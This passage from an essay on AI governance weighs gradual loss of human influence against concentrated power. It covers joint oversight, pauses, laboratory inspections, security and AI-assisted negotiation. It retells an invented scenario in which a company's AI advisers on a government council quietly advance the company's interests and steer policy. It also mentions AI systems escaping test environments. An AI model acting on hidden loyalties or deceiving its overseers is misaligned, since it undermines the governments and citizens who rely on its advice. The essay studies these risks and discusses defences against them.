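Hadshar illustrates the danger with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn to do AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a classified council. Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president later tries to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails. The AI systems are quietly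 advancing Apex's interests. In this case, centralising development to prevent a takeover would have made a human power grab easier.

According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and he suggested some form of joint oversight by several democratic governments instead. Obsolete objects that a democratic process would first ask whether people want companies to build the technology at all. This is a fair criticism of any plan that starts with the companies' goal and consults the public only about the details.

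Joint oversight would be safest if every government had to approve a dangerous step, so any one of them could stop it. If three governments each had a 10% chance of supporting an abuse of power, and they decided independently, all three would support it in only 1 of 1,000 cases. If each also had a 50% chance of independently noticing a technical danger, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. Shared AI advisers could remove this protection by giving all three the same bad advice, as in Hadshar's story.

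### Work that might help against both

Slowing AI progress looks useful against both dangers. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*. But a pause that applies only to new models gives safety researchers time while companies keep replacing staff with existing models. If the public is already losing 10% of its leverage a year, it could have 73% of its current leverage left after a three-year pause of this kind. The pause helps against gradual loss only if people also use the time to pass laws or if it slows the adoption of AI.

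Better visibility into laboratories passes the test more easily. Apollo Research wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI research process they have automated. Such reports could warn of a dangerous acceleration and show when people inside the companies had stopped making important decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the funders in Manifund's bulletin, is offering a prize of $5–20 million for starting supervised inspections between competing laboratories. These would look for security failures such as AI systems escaping from test environments.

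Inspections of laboratories wouldn't reveal how banks or ministries use AI, so they can't replace measurements of human influence outside the laboratories. If only a government saw the inspection results, it would gain an advantage over its citizens. Publishing as much of the results as security allows would make inspections more useful against both gradual loss of human influence and concentrated power.

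Security helps with both dangers if it stops people from stealing a model or secretly changing its loyalties. Hadshar recommends strong internal security to prevent such secret changes, because a company's own executives may be the threat. The same precautions could help a company hide its strongest systems from the public and keep their benefits to itself. Security measures therefore need to allow access for independent auditors, and perhaps wider access to models that are safe to share.

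Improving how groups make decisions would help governments agree on a treaty and citizens notice when they are losing influence. Amodei has proposed using AI to gather people's opinions and find common ground. Duvenaud is less sure that smarter advice would make cooperation easier. He imagines countries in an arms race that each have a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make threats they can't withdraw. A country with a weaker diplomat might also refuse any deal for fear of a trap.

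Researchers could begin to test this with AI systems of unequal ability and real people who have to live with the agreement. They should also check how well those people negotiate after they stop using the AI, since a tool that improves people's decisions now could leave them less able to make later ones on their own.
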